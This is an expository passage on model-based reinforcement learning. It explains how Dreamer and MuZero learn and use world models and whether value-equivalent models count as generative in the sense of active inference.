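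The decoder's likelihood is also simpler than the notation suggests, because Dreamer trains it on squared error. This amounts to assuming that observations scatter around the prediction with a fixed variance, as Taniguchi and colleagues point out for models of this type. The decoder therefore doesn't learn that some pixels are harder to predict than others. If the model is unsure whether a door ahead is open, it has to represent that uncertainty through different samples of z that decode to different pictures.

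Dreamer's loss is never smaller than the free energy of the same step, because the threshold and the extra KL term only add to it. The loss is therefore still an upper bound on surprise, though a loose one. But training no longer moves the encoder in the direction that would reduce the free energy fastest, so the encoder is only roughly the approximate posterior that active inference requires.

### Imagination

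The papers use *imagination* for the rollouts from which the actor and critic learn. A rollout goes as follows.

1. Training takes a latent state that the model computed from a stored observation, so every rollout starts from a situation the agent has actually been in.
2. The actor outputs a probability for each action, and the program draws one.
3. The sequence model computes the next h from the latent state and the action, and the dynamics predictor supplies the next z. There is no new observation, so the encoder plays no part.
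4. The reward predictor and the continuation predictor estimate what the new state brings, and the critic estimates the return from there on.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat. The main text gives a horizon of 16 and the table of settings in the 2023 paper gives 15, probably because one count includes the starting state. A batch of 16 sequences of 64 steps each provides up to 1,024 starting states.

Fifteen steps would be far too few if the agent ignored everything after them, since a Minecraft player needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond. The critic makes up for this. Dreamer scores each imagined step with a *λ-return*, which blends the predicted rewards with the critic's estimates:

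Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ [ (1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁ ]

- rₜ is the predicted reward, and cₜ the predicted continuation flag, which cuts off everything later when the episode ends.
- γ is the discount factor, 0.997, which corresponds to a horizon of about 333 steps.
- vₜ₊₁ is the critic's estimate for the next state.
- λ, set to 0.95, determines how much weight goes to the rest of the rollout and how much to the critic.

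At the last step the rollout has nothing more to offer, so the return is simply the critic's estimate.

In the corridor, with γ back at 0.9, suppose Dreamer's critic has the same values as a temporal-difference learner that has raised C's value to 0.5 and B's to 0.225. Imagination starts in B, and the actor happens to draw "down" twice. The model predicts no reward for the move to C, then a reward of 1 and the end of the episode. The return from C is 1, and the return from B is 0.9 × (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 1), or about 0.88. A single imagined run has therefore produced a target of about 0.88 for B without the agent having to move, compared with the temporal-difference learner's target of 0.45.

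The critic learns to predict these returns. Because returns can cluster around very different values, Hafner and colleagues have it predict a distribution of possible returns and then use the average. The critic also trains on stored sequences, with a loss weight of 0.3, which helps when rewards are hard for the model to predict.

The actor learns from the difference between the return and the critic's estimate. In the example, moving down from B returned 0.88 and the critic's estimate was 0.225, so training raises the probability of "down" in B. A return below the estimate would have lowered that probability. A small bonus for randomness in the actor's choices keeps it exploring. Dreamer scales large returns down before applying the bonus, so the same bonus setting works whether a task gives thousands of points or only a few.

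Each rollout follows a single sequence of actions without branching, and the program never directly compares two rollouts from the same state. Dreamer still tries both "up" and "down" in B, because the actor samples its actions at random and training repeats the procedure from many states. Dreamer compares the result of each action with the critic's estimate, because that estimate approximates the average return under the actor's current behaviour.

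### What Dreamer computes when it acts

Hafner and colleagues write that when Dreamer interacts with its environment, it picks actions "by sampling from the actor network without lookahead". At each step, the sequence model updates h using the previous latent state and action, the encoder combines h with the new observation to produce z, and the actor turns h and z into probabilities from which the program draws an action.

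Dreamer does not use the critic or the other parts of the world model to choose the action. It does not predict the outcomes of candidate actions or compare their returns. In the corridor, a trained Dreamer in B goes down because earlier rollouts made "down" probable there.

Dreamer still uses part of its generative model while acting. The actor receives a latent state rather than a raw image. Two components of the world model update this state at every step, which lets the actor respond to things that are no longer in view. These components cover only the past and the present. The part of the model that covers the future runs only in training, and whether that is enough for the selection condition is a separate question.

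### Where the latent state gets its content

A latent state might represent whatever helps the model reproduce the agent's observations, or only whatever helps it predict rewards. The difference matters for the comparison with active inference, because a state that tracked only reward would be a poor candidate for a belief about the causes of sensations.

Hafner and colleagues tested this on 14 varied tasks. They trained one version of Dreamer in which errors in predicting rewards and values could not change the latent state, and another in which errors in reconstructing observations could not change it. Both versions kept the networks that produce these errors. In the second version, for instance, the decoder could still learn to turn latent states into images, but its errors no longer affected what those states contained.

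Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction signal, and the reward and value signals further improved it on some of the tasks. The paper contrasts this with earlier algorithms, including MuZero, whose representations rely on predicting rewards and values. It presents the results as learning curves without a table of scores, so it is easier to tell which signal mattered more than by how much.

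So the content of Dreamer's latent states comes mainly from what the agent observes, and would be of much the same kind if the task had a different reward, as one would expect of a generative model in Friston's sense. However, the experiment can't show that reconstruction is indispensable, because it removed one signal without changing the agent's other settings. An agent designed around a different signal might do better. *MuDreamer* (2024) and *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) are attempts to build such agents, which learn without reconstructing observations.

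### Dreamer 4

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap replaced most of the parts of Dreamer described so far. They wanted a model that could learn from large collections of video, which the earlier kind of recurrent model lacks the capacity to do. Dreamer 4 has about two billion parameters, ten times as many as the default DreamerV3, and learns to play Minecraft from recordings of human players.

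The new world model has two parts, which learn one after the other. The *tokenizer* compresses each video frame into a set of continuous numbers and learns by reconstructing frames, including some with missing patches. It then stays fixed while the *dynamics model* learns to predict the compressed version of the next frame from earlier frames and actions. The dynamics model is a transformer, the type of network used in large language models.

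The dynamics model makes its predictions by *diffusion*. In training, Hafner and colleagues add random noise to the compressed frames, and the network learns to recover the clean versions. To predict a new frame, the network starts from pure noise and cleans it up in four passes. Ordinary diffusion models may need 64 passes or more, but this network also takes the step size as input, so it learns to remove the noise in a few large steps. Different starting noise can lead to different frames, so the prediction is still a draw from a distribution.

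This change removes the recurrent state, the categorical latents and the KL terms. The training matches free energy less closely, because no single objective trains the prior, the likelihood and the posterior together. Hafner and colleagues cite work by Diederik Kingma and Ruiqi Gao that interprets diffusion objectives as a form of the ELBO, so the dynamics model still has a connection to it. Murphy describes the whole model as a distribution over the next latent state given recent ones and the action, plus an encoder and a decoder between pixels and latent states, which is still the outline of a generative model.

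The latent state changes more between DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4. DreamerV3's state is a summary of the agent's situation, built up over time. Dreamer 4's is closer to a compressed picture of what is on the screen, and the network works out everything else from the sequence of recent pictures. That sequence is limited to 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds of play, so if the player turned away from a furnace ten seconds ago, the model's input has no record of it. Dreamer 4 predicts observations more directly than DreamerV3 does, but its latent states are less like hidden causes.

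Dreamer 4 learns in three phases. Hafner and colleagues first train the world model on 2,541 hours of recorded play. They then add outputs that predict the players' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks, which gives the agent a policy that imitates people. In the last phase, the world model no longer changes, and the policy improves through reinforcement learning on rollouts inside it, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitation policy. The agent doesn't play the game until it is evaluated. DreamerV3, by contrast, played while it learned, and its model trained on the results of its own actions. Like DreamerV3, Dreamer 4 doesn't search when it chooses an action, so it uses rollouts only in training.

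In 1,000 one-hour episodes, Dreamer 4 crafted an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. An imitation agent built on Google's Gemma 3, a model trained on images and text, crafted the iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Training in imagination improved on imitation alone, especially on harder items. DreamerV3 found diamonds in about 0.4% of episodes by the end of its training, but that result isn't comparable to Dreamer 4's because DreamerV3 used simplified crafting actions and blocks that broke faster than normal.

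Hafner and colleagues also measured how much the model depends on records of the players' actions. They trained it on all the video but supplied the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours. On a scale where 0% is a model trained without actions and 100% is one trained with all of them, its predictions reached 85% on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another. When they withheld every action from two regions of the game that look quite unlike the rest, the model still reached 76% and 80% there. A network trained mostly on video without action labels can therefore become a world model with fairly little labelled experience.

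The improvements make the model larger and, as Murphy notes, slower to sample from, but they also make it accurate enough for a policy to learn entirely from its rollouts.

### Does Dreamer predict what it would observe?

Dreamer's trained model can predict what the agent would sense, as the observation condition requires. Hafner and colleagues tested it on unseen videos of a maze and a four-legged robot. Given five images from a video and the full list of actions, it predicted the next 45 frames without any further images. With Dreamer 4, a person can also steer the model with a mouse and keyboard and watch the predicted game respond in real time. Players completed 14 of 16 set tasks in the predicted game, such as building a wall.

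However, the rollouts that train the policy contain only latent states, actions, rewards and continuation flags, so neither the actor nor the critic receives a decoded observation. The decoder influences these rollouts only through its earlier effect on the latent states. If someone froze a trained world model and deleted its decoder, the actor and critic could keep learning from the same rollouts. In Dreamer 4, the world model is frozen by this stage, and Hafner and colleagues decode the imagined sequences only so that people can look at them.

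A model can predict an observation without computing it, because a belief can already determine what the agent would sense. If the agent in the dark corridor gives C a probability of 0.82, then the chance that its sensor would fire there is about 0.75, whether or not anybody does the multiplication. Similarly, each of Dreamer's latent states corresponds, through the decoder, to a predicted observation, and the experiment on the 14 tasks shows that the states got most of their content from having to support this correspondence.

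An active inference agent must predict future observations to score an imagined future, because both terms of the expected free energy, as Taniguchi and colleagues write it, depend on them. Dreamer can score an imagined future without predicting observations, because its reward predictor works directly from the latent state.

A stricter condition requiring predicted observations themselves to help determine the agent's actions would therefore exclude Dreamer. But Dreamer meets the current observation condition, which concerns what the model represents.

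## How does MuZero learn its model and search with it?

A trained Dreamer acts without lookahead, but MuZero runs its model forward each time it chooses an action. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced the agent in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, and the final version of the paper appeared in Nature in 2020. *MuZero* (2020), DeepMind's announcement, traces the agent back to AlphaGo, which beat human players at Go in 2016, and AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi from scratch. AlphaZero searched ahead with a perfect simulator of each game, which MuZero replaces with a model learned from experience.

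Using its learned model, MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games without being given their rules. The same algorithm reached a median score of 2,041% of the human level across 57 Atari games, against 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier agent, which had no model.

### Three functions

MuZero's model consists of three neural networks. The superscript on a latent state counts predicted steps, so s⁰ is the latent state for the agent's actual situation and s³ is the one three imagined actions later.

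- Representation function: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)
- Dynamics function: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)
- Prediction function: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h turns recent observations into a latent state. In Go and shogi it reads the last 8 board positions, and in chess the last 100, because some draws depend on what happened many moves ago. In Atari it reads the last 32 frames and the 32 actions that led to them. This Atari input contains about 1.2 million numbers, which h reduces to 9,216.

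The dynamics function g takes a latent state and an action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state. It can run on its own output for any number of steps. The prediction function f takes a latent state and outputs a probability p for each action and an estimate v of the return from that state onward. Researchers call p the *policy prior* because it is the network's estimate of which actions are good before any search.

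Unlike Dreamer's, MuZero's latent state is deterministic and carries no memory from one real step to the next. The agent computes s⁰ afresh from its window of observations whenever it acts, so it can't use observations from before the window. In the dark corridor, the numbers in MuZero's latent state could still encode that the agent is probably in C, but no part of the model is designed to hold a probability for each hidden cause.

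The function g is also deterministic, so it gives a single next state for each state and action. A model in reinforcement learning normally gives a probability distribution over next states instead, as Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. Schrittwieser and colleagues left random transitions to future work.

### What the loss contains

MuZero plays with its latest networks and stores what happened. Training then draws short segments from the store, each with the actions that the agent really took. It applies h to the observations at the start of the segment and then applies g five times in a row, feeding in the real actions. At each step it compares the predictions with what followed. The loss in the Nature version is

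L = Σₖ₌₀…₅ [ l_p(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) + l_v(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) ] + Σₖ₌₁…₅ l_r(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + c‖θ‖²

- l_p is the policy error. The target π is the result of the search that the agent ran at that moment of the game, expressed as the share of its visits that went to each action.
- l_v is the value error. In board games the target z is the final result: −1, 0 or 1. In Atari it is the sum of the next ten discounted rewards plus a discounted estimate of everything later, which comes from the search at that later point.
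- l_r is the reward error, and its target u is the reward that the agent actually received. The board games leave this term out, since nothing scores until the end.
- c‖θ‖² is a small penalty on large network weights.

Suppose MuZero is learning the original corridor, where it can see which cell it is in, and the stored segment starts in B and goes down twice. With γ = 0.9, the reward and value targets are as follows.

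| Step | Action fed to g | Reward target | Value target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (in B) | None | None | 0.9 |
| 1 (in C) | Down | 0 | 1 |
| 2 (in the exit) | Down | 1 | 0 |
| 3 to 5 | Any | 0 | 0 |

The last row is there because training treats the end of an episode as a state the agent can never leave. Suppose an untrained network gives B a value of 0.5. With the squared error MuZero uses in board games, this adds 0.4², or 0.16, to the loss. If the search in B gave 90% of its visits to "down" and the prior was split evenly, the policy error is 0.69. This error would fall to 0.33 if the prior matched the search exactly.

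In every row up to the exit, Dreamer would also have the observation as a target, which MuZero does not. The view from cell B goes into h at the start, but the view from C never enters the unrolled model, either as an input or as a target. It affects training only indirectly, through the search the agent ran from that view when it was really in C. The outcome of that search is now the policy target for step 1. The model therefore learns about C only from what the agent did there and how well things went afterwards.

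The loss requires the latent state that g predicts for C to lead to the same rewards, values and policies as the one that h would compute from C itself, but the two states needn't be equal. Schrittwieser and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage because the agent can invent any internal dynamics that lead to accurate planning. MuZero is one of several methods that aim for value equivalence, meaning that planning in the model gives the same values as planning in the real environment.

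MuZero's loss lacks most of the free energy formula. MuZero has no approximate posterior, no KL divergence between a belief and a prior, and no likelihood for observations. Its reward error does resemble Dreamer's prediction loss. In Atari, the network predicts the reward as probabilities over the 601 whole numbers from −300 to 300, and the error is large when the actual reward had a low probability. But a target of 3.7 is encoded as a weight of 0.3 on 3 and 0.7 on 4, which represents the number 3.7 and not uncertainty about it. The search uses only the average of the predicted distribution.

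MuZero's targets also depend heavily on its own search. The search combines the networks' estimates into a better policy, the networks learn to predict that policy, and the next search starts from better estimates. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) points out that MuZero inherits this loop from AlphaZero. MuZero therefore uses its rollouts both to choose the current action and to train the networks that guide later ones.

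### Searching over latent states

There are about 130,000 ways to play the first two moves on an empty Go board, and MuZero examines far fewer positions than that, so its search has to be selective. It uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which gradually builds a tree of possible futures and mostly explores the branches that look best.

Each node of the tree is a latent state, with s⁰ at the root, and each branch is an action. For every branch, MuZero stores the visit count N, the average value Q, the prior P, the predicted reward and the next latent state. It then runs repeated *simulations*, each with three stages.

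1. **Selection.** Starting from the root, the program follows the branch with the highest score, then the highest-scoring branch from there, until it takes an action that it has not tried before at that point.
2. **Expansion.** The program runs g once to get the reward and latent state for the new action, and f once to get a value and a prior. The new state joins the tree.
3. **Backup.** The program works back up the path to the root, adding up the predicted rewards and the new value, with the usual discounts. It uses the result to update Q and N on every branch along the way.

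MuZero ran 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari, which has at most 18 actions. In training, it unrolled the model for five steps in both. A search can look further than five steps ahead because g can run on its own output. Each simulation calls g and f at most once each.

In the first simulation of a search from B in the corridor, the program tries "down". The model predicts a reward of 0 and a value of 0.8 for the new state, so the estimated return for "down" is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. In the second simulation, the program goes down again and then tries "down" from the new state. The model predicts a reward of 0.95 and a value of 0 afterwards, so the estimated return from B is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. This estimate uses a predicted reward where the first used the predicted value of the new state. Q for "down" becomes the average of the two estimates, about 0.79.

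An older style of Monte Carlo tree search estimated the value of a new state by playing on at random until the game ended. As He and colleagues explain, MuZero uses its learned value instead, and uses the policy prior to steer the selection stage. Both the learned value and the prior are necessary in a game like Go, where random play is a poor guide to who is winning and most legal moves are bad.

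The search also has to work without a simulator of the rules. AlphaZero's simulator ruled out illegal moves everywhere in the tree and stopped the search when a game ended. MuZero can check which moves are legal only at the root, where the real game is available. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the prior to give illegal moves a low probability, which the network learns to do because those moves never occur in the stored games. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network should keep predicting the same value. In two-player games, the tree includes the opponent's moves as well as the agent's, and the backup counts a position that is good for the opponent as bad for the agent.

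When the simulations are finished, MuZero chooses according to the visit counts at the root:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/T) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/T)

The *temperature* T determines how strongly the choice favours the most visited action. In Atari, T was 1 for the first half of training, then 0.5, then 0.25, so that the agent explored more at first and chose the most visited action more often later. Choosing by visit count is safer than choosing by average value, because an action tried only once can have a high average by luck.

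### How the prior can outweigh the value

The score that guides selection is

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(ΣN) / (1 + N(a))

Here ΣN is the total number of visits to all actions at that node. The factor c starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of visits, reaching about 1.29 after 800. MuZero rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the tree so far, so that the same formula works for games with very different scores.

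Suppose a node has two actions, left and right, with these statistics.

| | Prior P | Visits N | Value Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.8 × √3 / 3 ≈ 1.08 |
| Right | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.2 × √3 / 2 ≈ 0.82 |

Right has the higher value, but the search goes left because the prior strongly favours left and neither action has had many visits. As the search visits left more often, the bonus for left shrinks and the bonus for right grows. If the values stayed the same, the search would go left four times in a row and then try right.

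The number of simulations can therefore change which action the agent usually takes. With the values still fixed, left would receive about 34 of the first 50 visits, so an agent that ran 50 simulations, as MuZero does in Atari, would usually go left. After 800 visits, left would have about 255, and the agent would usually go right. The choice also depends on the temperature T. With 34 visits against 16, the agent goes left 68% of the time when T is 1 and about 95% when T is 0.25.

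In a real search the values would change as the tree grew, perhaps in favour of left. But the example shows that MuZero's choice combines a comparison of predicted consequences with a habit that the policy network has learned from earlier searches. The choice depends mostly on the habit in a small search and mostly on the comparison in a large one. How much the comparison adds once training is over depends on the game and has to be measured by experiment.

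### When one action can have several outcomes

A deterministic model suits chess, where a move always has the same effect on the board. It is less suitable when chance plays a part, or when hidden information makes the world look random to the agent.

Suppose that whenever the agent arrives in B, a coin toss decides which of the two end cells will give the reward, and a sign shows the result. Both end cells are two moves from B, so an agent that reads the sign can always get a return of 0.9. Now suppose a deterministic model learns from an agent that moves at random. The model has only one latent state for arriving in B, and that state can't contain the result of the toss. Going up twice and going down twice are each rewarded half the time, so the model learns to predict a reward of 0.5 for both. Searching with this model gives a best return of 0.45, half of what the agent could get by reading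 the sign.

Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, addressed this by having a network learn discrete codes for the different ways the environment might respond to an action. The search then branches over codes as well as actions. They tested the method on chess, treating the opponent as part of the environment so that the same move could lead to many positions. Their agent beat a version of MuZero that learned from the same kind of fixed record of games.

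Stochastic MuZero (2022) added this idea to MuZero. It splits each transition into two steps (Schrittwieser, 2022, *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*). A deterministic step leads from a state and an action to an *afterstate*, the situation after the action but before any chance event. In backgammon, this is the board after a player has moved and before the next roll of the dice. A random step then leads from the afterstate to the next state, depending on which *chance outcome* occurs. The search tree has nodes for both states and afterstates. At states, the program picks actions with the same score as before, and at afterstates it draws a chance outcome according to the model's probabilities.

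In the example with the sign, the model could learn two outcomes, each with probability one half. The best plan is to go up after one outcome and down after the other. Each plan returns 0.9, so the average is also 0.9, which is the correct value.

How the model learns these outcomes bears on whether it is generative. According to *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (2022), which Schrittwieser posted under the name Mononofu, an encoder turns the next real observation into one of 32 codes during training. The model has to predict this code from the afterstate alone. The loss is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the correct code.

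This is close to the dynamics loss in Dreamer, with the encoder's code acting as the posterior and the model's prediction as the prior. Since the encoder picks a single code, the KL divergence between the two equals that negative log probability. So Stochastic MuZero, unlike the original MuZero, learns a distribution over what might happen next and corrects it against observations. But a choice among 32 codes carries at most 5 bits, and there is still no decoder. The codes need to preserve only what helps to predict rewards, values, policies and later codes.

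The learned codes correspond well to the sources of chance in each game. In Go, which has no chance, the model learned a single outcome and played as well as the original MuZero. In backgammon it learned 21 outcomes, the number of distinct rolls of two dice. It also played better than the Grandmaster setting of GNU Backgammon, a conventional program that examines several million positions per move. In the pseudocode, Stochastic MuZero uses 1,600 simulations. In the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, it did better than earlier programs that had the game's real simulator.

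Other extensions of MuZero, such as versions for any kind of action space and for learning from a fixed record of play, do not change what its model predicts. Variants that add a loss tying the latent states to observations matter more here, because they weaken the claim that the model predicts only reward, value and policy.

More recent agents combine features of MuZero and Dreamer. By 2025 researchers had built agents for continuous control that use discrete codes and random transitions, plan when they act and, like MuZero, have no decoder. Dreamer-CDP keeps Dreamer's training in imagination but drops its decoder. Designers can now choose separately whether a model has random transitions, whether it predicts observations and whether the agent plans with it when it acts.

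### One step of the search

In the dark corridor, suppose the original MuZero's earlier readings and moves show that it is in B. The search tries going down. The dynamics function returns an immediate reward of about 0 and a new latent state. From that state, the prediction function estimates the reward the agent can expect afterwards, a value of about 1, and produces a prior over which actions to try next, which favours going down again.

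The step doesn't predict whether the lamp sensor would fire. The latent state may contain enough information to work this out, but MuZero has no component that would do so. The step also gives no measure of uncertainty. If the agent's earlier readings were consistent with both A and B, the step would still lead to one latent state with one value.

MuZero's search also leaves out anything the agent might find out along the way. The representation function runs only at the root, so every later latent state depends entirely on the root and the imagined actions. An active inference agent would count the chance to read the sensor as a reason to go to C. In MuZero's search, only predicted rewards and values can make going to C attractive. Stochastic MuZero partly closes this gap, since each chance outcome stands for something the agent would learn from its next observation. In backgammon it can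 plan a different continuation for each of the 21 rolls, though it can't predict what the board would look like after any of them.

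## Can a model that predicts rewards but not observations be generative?

MuZero is trained to predict rewards, values and policies, but not observations. Whether its model can still be generative depends partly on how much of the world it must represent to make those predictions accurately. Researchers have worked this out mathematically in studies of *value equivalence*.

### Which models give the right values

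Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the calculation that planning repeats. Take a policy π and any function v that gives each state a number. The *Bellman operator* T_π turns v into a new function:

(T_π v)(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

Here E averages over the actions a that π would choose in state s and over the next states s′ that follow. Anyone who applies the operator again and again, from any starting function, ends up with the value function of π. A learned model has an operator of its own, T̃_π, which uses the model's rewards and transitions in place of the real ones. The model is value equivalent to the environment, with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

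T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

Whether a model is value equivalent depends heavily on the choice of the two sets. Suppose an agent can go left into a red room or right into a blue room. Neither move gives a reward, but one step later the agent receives a reward of 1 in either room and the episode ends. With γ = 0.9, each room has a value of 1 and each move has a value of 0.9. A faulty model in which both moves lead to the red room also gives 0.9 for both moves, so it is value equivalent if V contains only the value function. An agent that plans with this model gets as much reward as one that plans with a correct model. The faulty model can use one latent state for both rooms, in which case it doesn't represent their colour.

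If we add to V a function that is 1 in the red room and 0 elsewhere, the faulty model is no longer value-equivalent. For this function, the true operator gives 0.9 for going left and 0 for going right, but the faulty model's operator gives 0.9 for both. Grimm and colleagues prove that, in general, adding policies or functions can only shrink the class of value-equivalent models, and that with all policies and all functions only the true model remains.

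They also bound how quickly the class shrinks. The two-room world has four states (the start, the two rooms and the end) and two actions, so its transition table has 24 free numbers. If the rewards are known and Π contains "always left" and "always right", two linearly independent functions leave at most 16 of these numbers free, three leave at most 8, and four leave none.

Even a model that passes this strictest test may not represent the rewards that can occur. Suppose a lever pays 2 or 0 with equal chance, and the episode then ends. The Bellman operator uses only the average reward, which is 1. A model that always predicts 1 is therefore value equivalent for every policy and every function, although the lever never pays 1.

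Researchers accept such losses because a model's capacity is limited. A small model that tries to predict every transition uses some of its capacity on details that don't affect planning. Grimm and colleagues compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained by maximum likelihood, the usual method, on two small grid worlds and a pole-balancing task. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, and on the grid worlds the gap was widest when the model had the least capacity.

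### What the link to MuZero proves

The set of all functions is more than planning needs. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, apply the operator k times instead of once and let k grow without limit. Every starting function then turns into a value function, so only the policies remain to be chosen. A model is *properly* value equivalent for the policies in Π if

ṽ_π = v_π for every π in Π,

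where ṽ_π is the value function of π in the model and v_π is its value function in the environment.

Many models satisfy proper value equivalence, even when Π contains every policy. The model that sends both moves to the red room is one of them, because no policy earns more in one room than in the other. In general, if some part of the state has no effect on any value, such as the background of an image, a properly equivalent model can give that part any dynamics at all. For example, Grimm and colleagues randomly picked a properly equivalent model of a grid world with four connected rooms. The model gave every policy its correct value, but the agent often moved diagonally in it, which the real grid doesn't allow.

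They also prove that if a model is properly value equivalent for all deterministic policies, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment.

In 2020 they had offered only a conjecture that value equivalence explains how MuZero learns its model. The 2021 paper supports it with an inequality:

C × E[ℓ] ≥ ‖ v_π − T̃_π^K v_π ‖²

- ℓ is a simplified version of MuZero's loss, and E averages it over the states that the agent visits.
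- π is the policy that the agent is following.
- K is the number of steps for which training unrolls the model, and T̃_π^K is the model's operator applied K times.
- C is a positive constant.

The right-hand side measures how far the model misses the true values of π when it runs K steps ahead. This error can't be large if the loss is small, so reducing MuZero's loss pushes the model towards proper value equivalence for π.

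The proof simplifies MuZero by replacing the categorical predictions with single numbers, leaving out the policy error, and treating the search's value target as the network's own value. It also assumes that the value error in the worst state is at most a fixed multiple of the average error.

The more important limit is that the inequality covers only one policy, while the guarantee of optimal planning requires covering all deterministic policies. If the optimal policy isn't among those covered, the model can be wrong about it. Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by storing past policies and adding their values to the loss, which gave a small but significant improvement across 57 Atari games.

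The inequality also doesn't imply that MuZero's model discards everything irrelevant to value. A model that kept the colour of the rooms could reach the same loss. Value equivalence describes what MuZero's training allows the model to discard, but we need experiments to find out what it actually discards.

### How much other simplifications keep

Researchers had simplified decision problems by treating different states as one long before MuZero. These simplifications, called *state abstractions*, range from strict to loose.

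Under a strict criterion, two states may share a representation only if everything the agent could observe from then on would be the same, so the red and blue rooms stay separate. *Bisimulation* is looser, merging states that give the same immediate rewards and lead with the same probabilities to the same merged states. It already merges the red and blue rooms, since each gives a reward of 1 and then the episode ends. Bisimulation preserves the dynamics only as far as they affect reward.

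Abstractions that preserve only values are looser still. Suppose we add a green room that gives no reward at first and a reward of 10/9 one step later. With γ = 0.9 its value is 1, the same as the red room's, so a value-based abstraction can merge the two rooms, but bisimulation can't. The loosest of these abstractions preserve only the best action. They could merge a room with value 1 and a room with value 5 if the agent should press the same button in both.

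MuZero has to predict the reward at each step as well as the value, so its loss separates the green room from the red one. It also predicts a policy, which separates rooms in which different actions are best. MuZero's training therefore demands more than equal values and is closer to bisimulation than the term "value equivalence" suggests. (Grimm and colleagues point out that the two ideas apply to different things. Bisimulation concerns which states may share a representation, and value equivalence concerns which models are interchangeable once the representation is fixed. MuZero learns both together.)

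### The argument that MuZero's model is not generative

The case against MuZero is short.

1. A generative model consists of prior beliefs about hidden causes and a likelihood that says how those causes produce observations.
2. MuZero has no likelihood for observations.
3. So MuZero's model is not generative.
4. A deep generative model is a generative model with further properties, such as reach into the future.
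5. So MuZero does not have a deep generative model, however far ahead it searches.

Lines 3 and 5 follow from the others, and line 4 is hard to dispute. Line 1 is Friston's definition. Line 2 is true in the sense that none of MuZero's three networks outputs a probability for a board position or a screen. But a model can determine what the agent would sense without computing it, as Dreamer's latent states do during imagination, so the lack of such an output doesn't quite establish line 2.

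Defenders of MuZero could say that a reward is itself an observation, or that the latent states capture enough of the world's structure to determine what the agent would observe. Both replies reject line 2. They could also reject line 1 by arguing that active inference can work without an explicit likelihood.

### Is a reward an observation?

In active inference, a modeller can treat reward as one of the agent's observations. A simulated rat, for example, might observe its location, a cue and the taste of food, with a prior that makes food the expected taste. If reward counts as an observation, MuZero's reward predictor is a likelihood. In Atari it also has the right form, since it assigns a probability to each possible reward.

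The lever that gives a reward of 2 or 0 shows why the form matters. A model that puts all its probability on a reward of 1 has the right value, but it gives both actual rewards probability zero, so its surprise is always infinite. A model that gives each reward a probability of one half has a surprise of ln 2, about 0.69, every time. Both models get the lever's value right, but only the second is a good generative model of its rewards. A categorical predictor like MuZero's can in principle represent both outcomes.

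But this reply is weaker than it seems. MuZero's loss has no reward term in the board games. Its value and policy targets, in both the board games and Atari, are not things the agent senses at the next step.

Where reward enters the model also matters. Taniguchi and colleagues compare active inference with *control as inference*, a related framework that also treats choosing actions as a problem in probability. In active inference, an agent's preferences are a probability distribution over observations. In control as inference, the modeller adds a separate variable for whether an action was optimal, with a probability proportional to the exponential of the reward, so reward enters independently of the model that generates observations. MuZero's reward predictor is closer to control as inference, since it predicts reward from a latent state and an action without modelling what else the agent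 would sense there.

MuZero receives whole screens and predicts only scores from them. Statisticians call a model that predicts one part of the data given another *discriminative*, whereas a generative model covers all the data. If MuZero's only sensation in Atari were its score, it would have a simple generative model of its sensations. If the agent also has a camera, the model does not predict whether the next room will look red or blue. The reply therefore makes MuZero's model generative with respect to reward, which does not meet the observation condition.

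### When costs reveal the state

The other way to reject line 2 is to argue that a model trained only on rewards may end up representing the hidden causes anyway. Researchers can prove this in at least one setting.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a classic control problem in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*. A system has a hidden state x, such as the position and speed of a weight on a damped spring. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the control, plus random noise. The controller sees only noisy linear measurements y of the state, and each step has a cost that is quadratic in the state and the control. If the system is known, the best controller uses a *Kalman filter* to estimate x from all past measurements and controls. This estimate is the mean of the exact posterior distribution over x.

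Tian and colleagues' algorithm starts without knowing the system. It applies random controls, records what happens, and learns to predict the total cost over the next several steps from the recent measurements and controls. It never learns to predict a measurement. The fitted predictor yields a function that maps the recent history to a latent state. They prove that, with enough data, this latent state approximates the Kalman filter's estimate, up to a change of coordinates. The learned controller's extra cost, compared with the best possible controller, shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of the record.

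The change of coordinates doesn't harm control, because costs depend on squared lengths, which stay the same when the latent space is rotated or reflected. But it causes a problem for a variant modelled on MuZero, which learns the transitions by predicting costs at future latent states. Each prediction step could come out in differently rotated coordinates, so the algorithm has to align them afterwards. Tian and colleagues suggest that MuZero avoids the problem by predicting several steps ahead.

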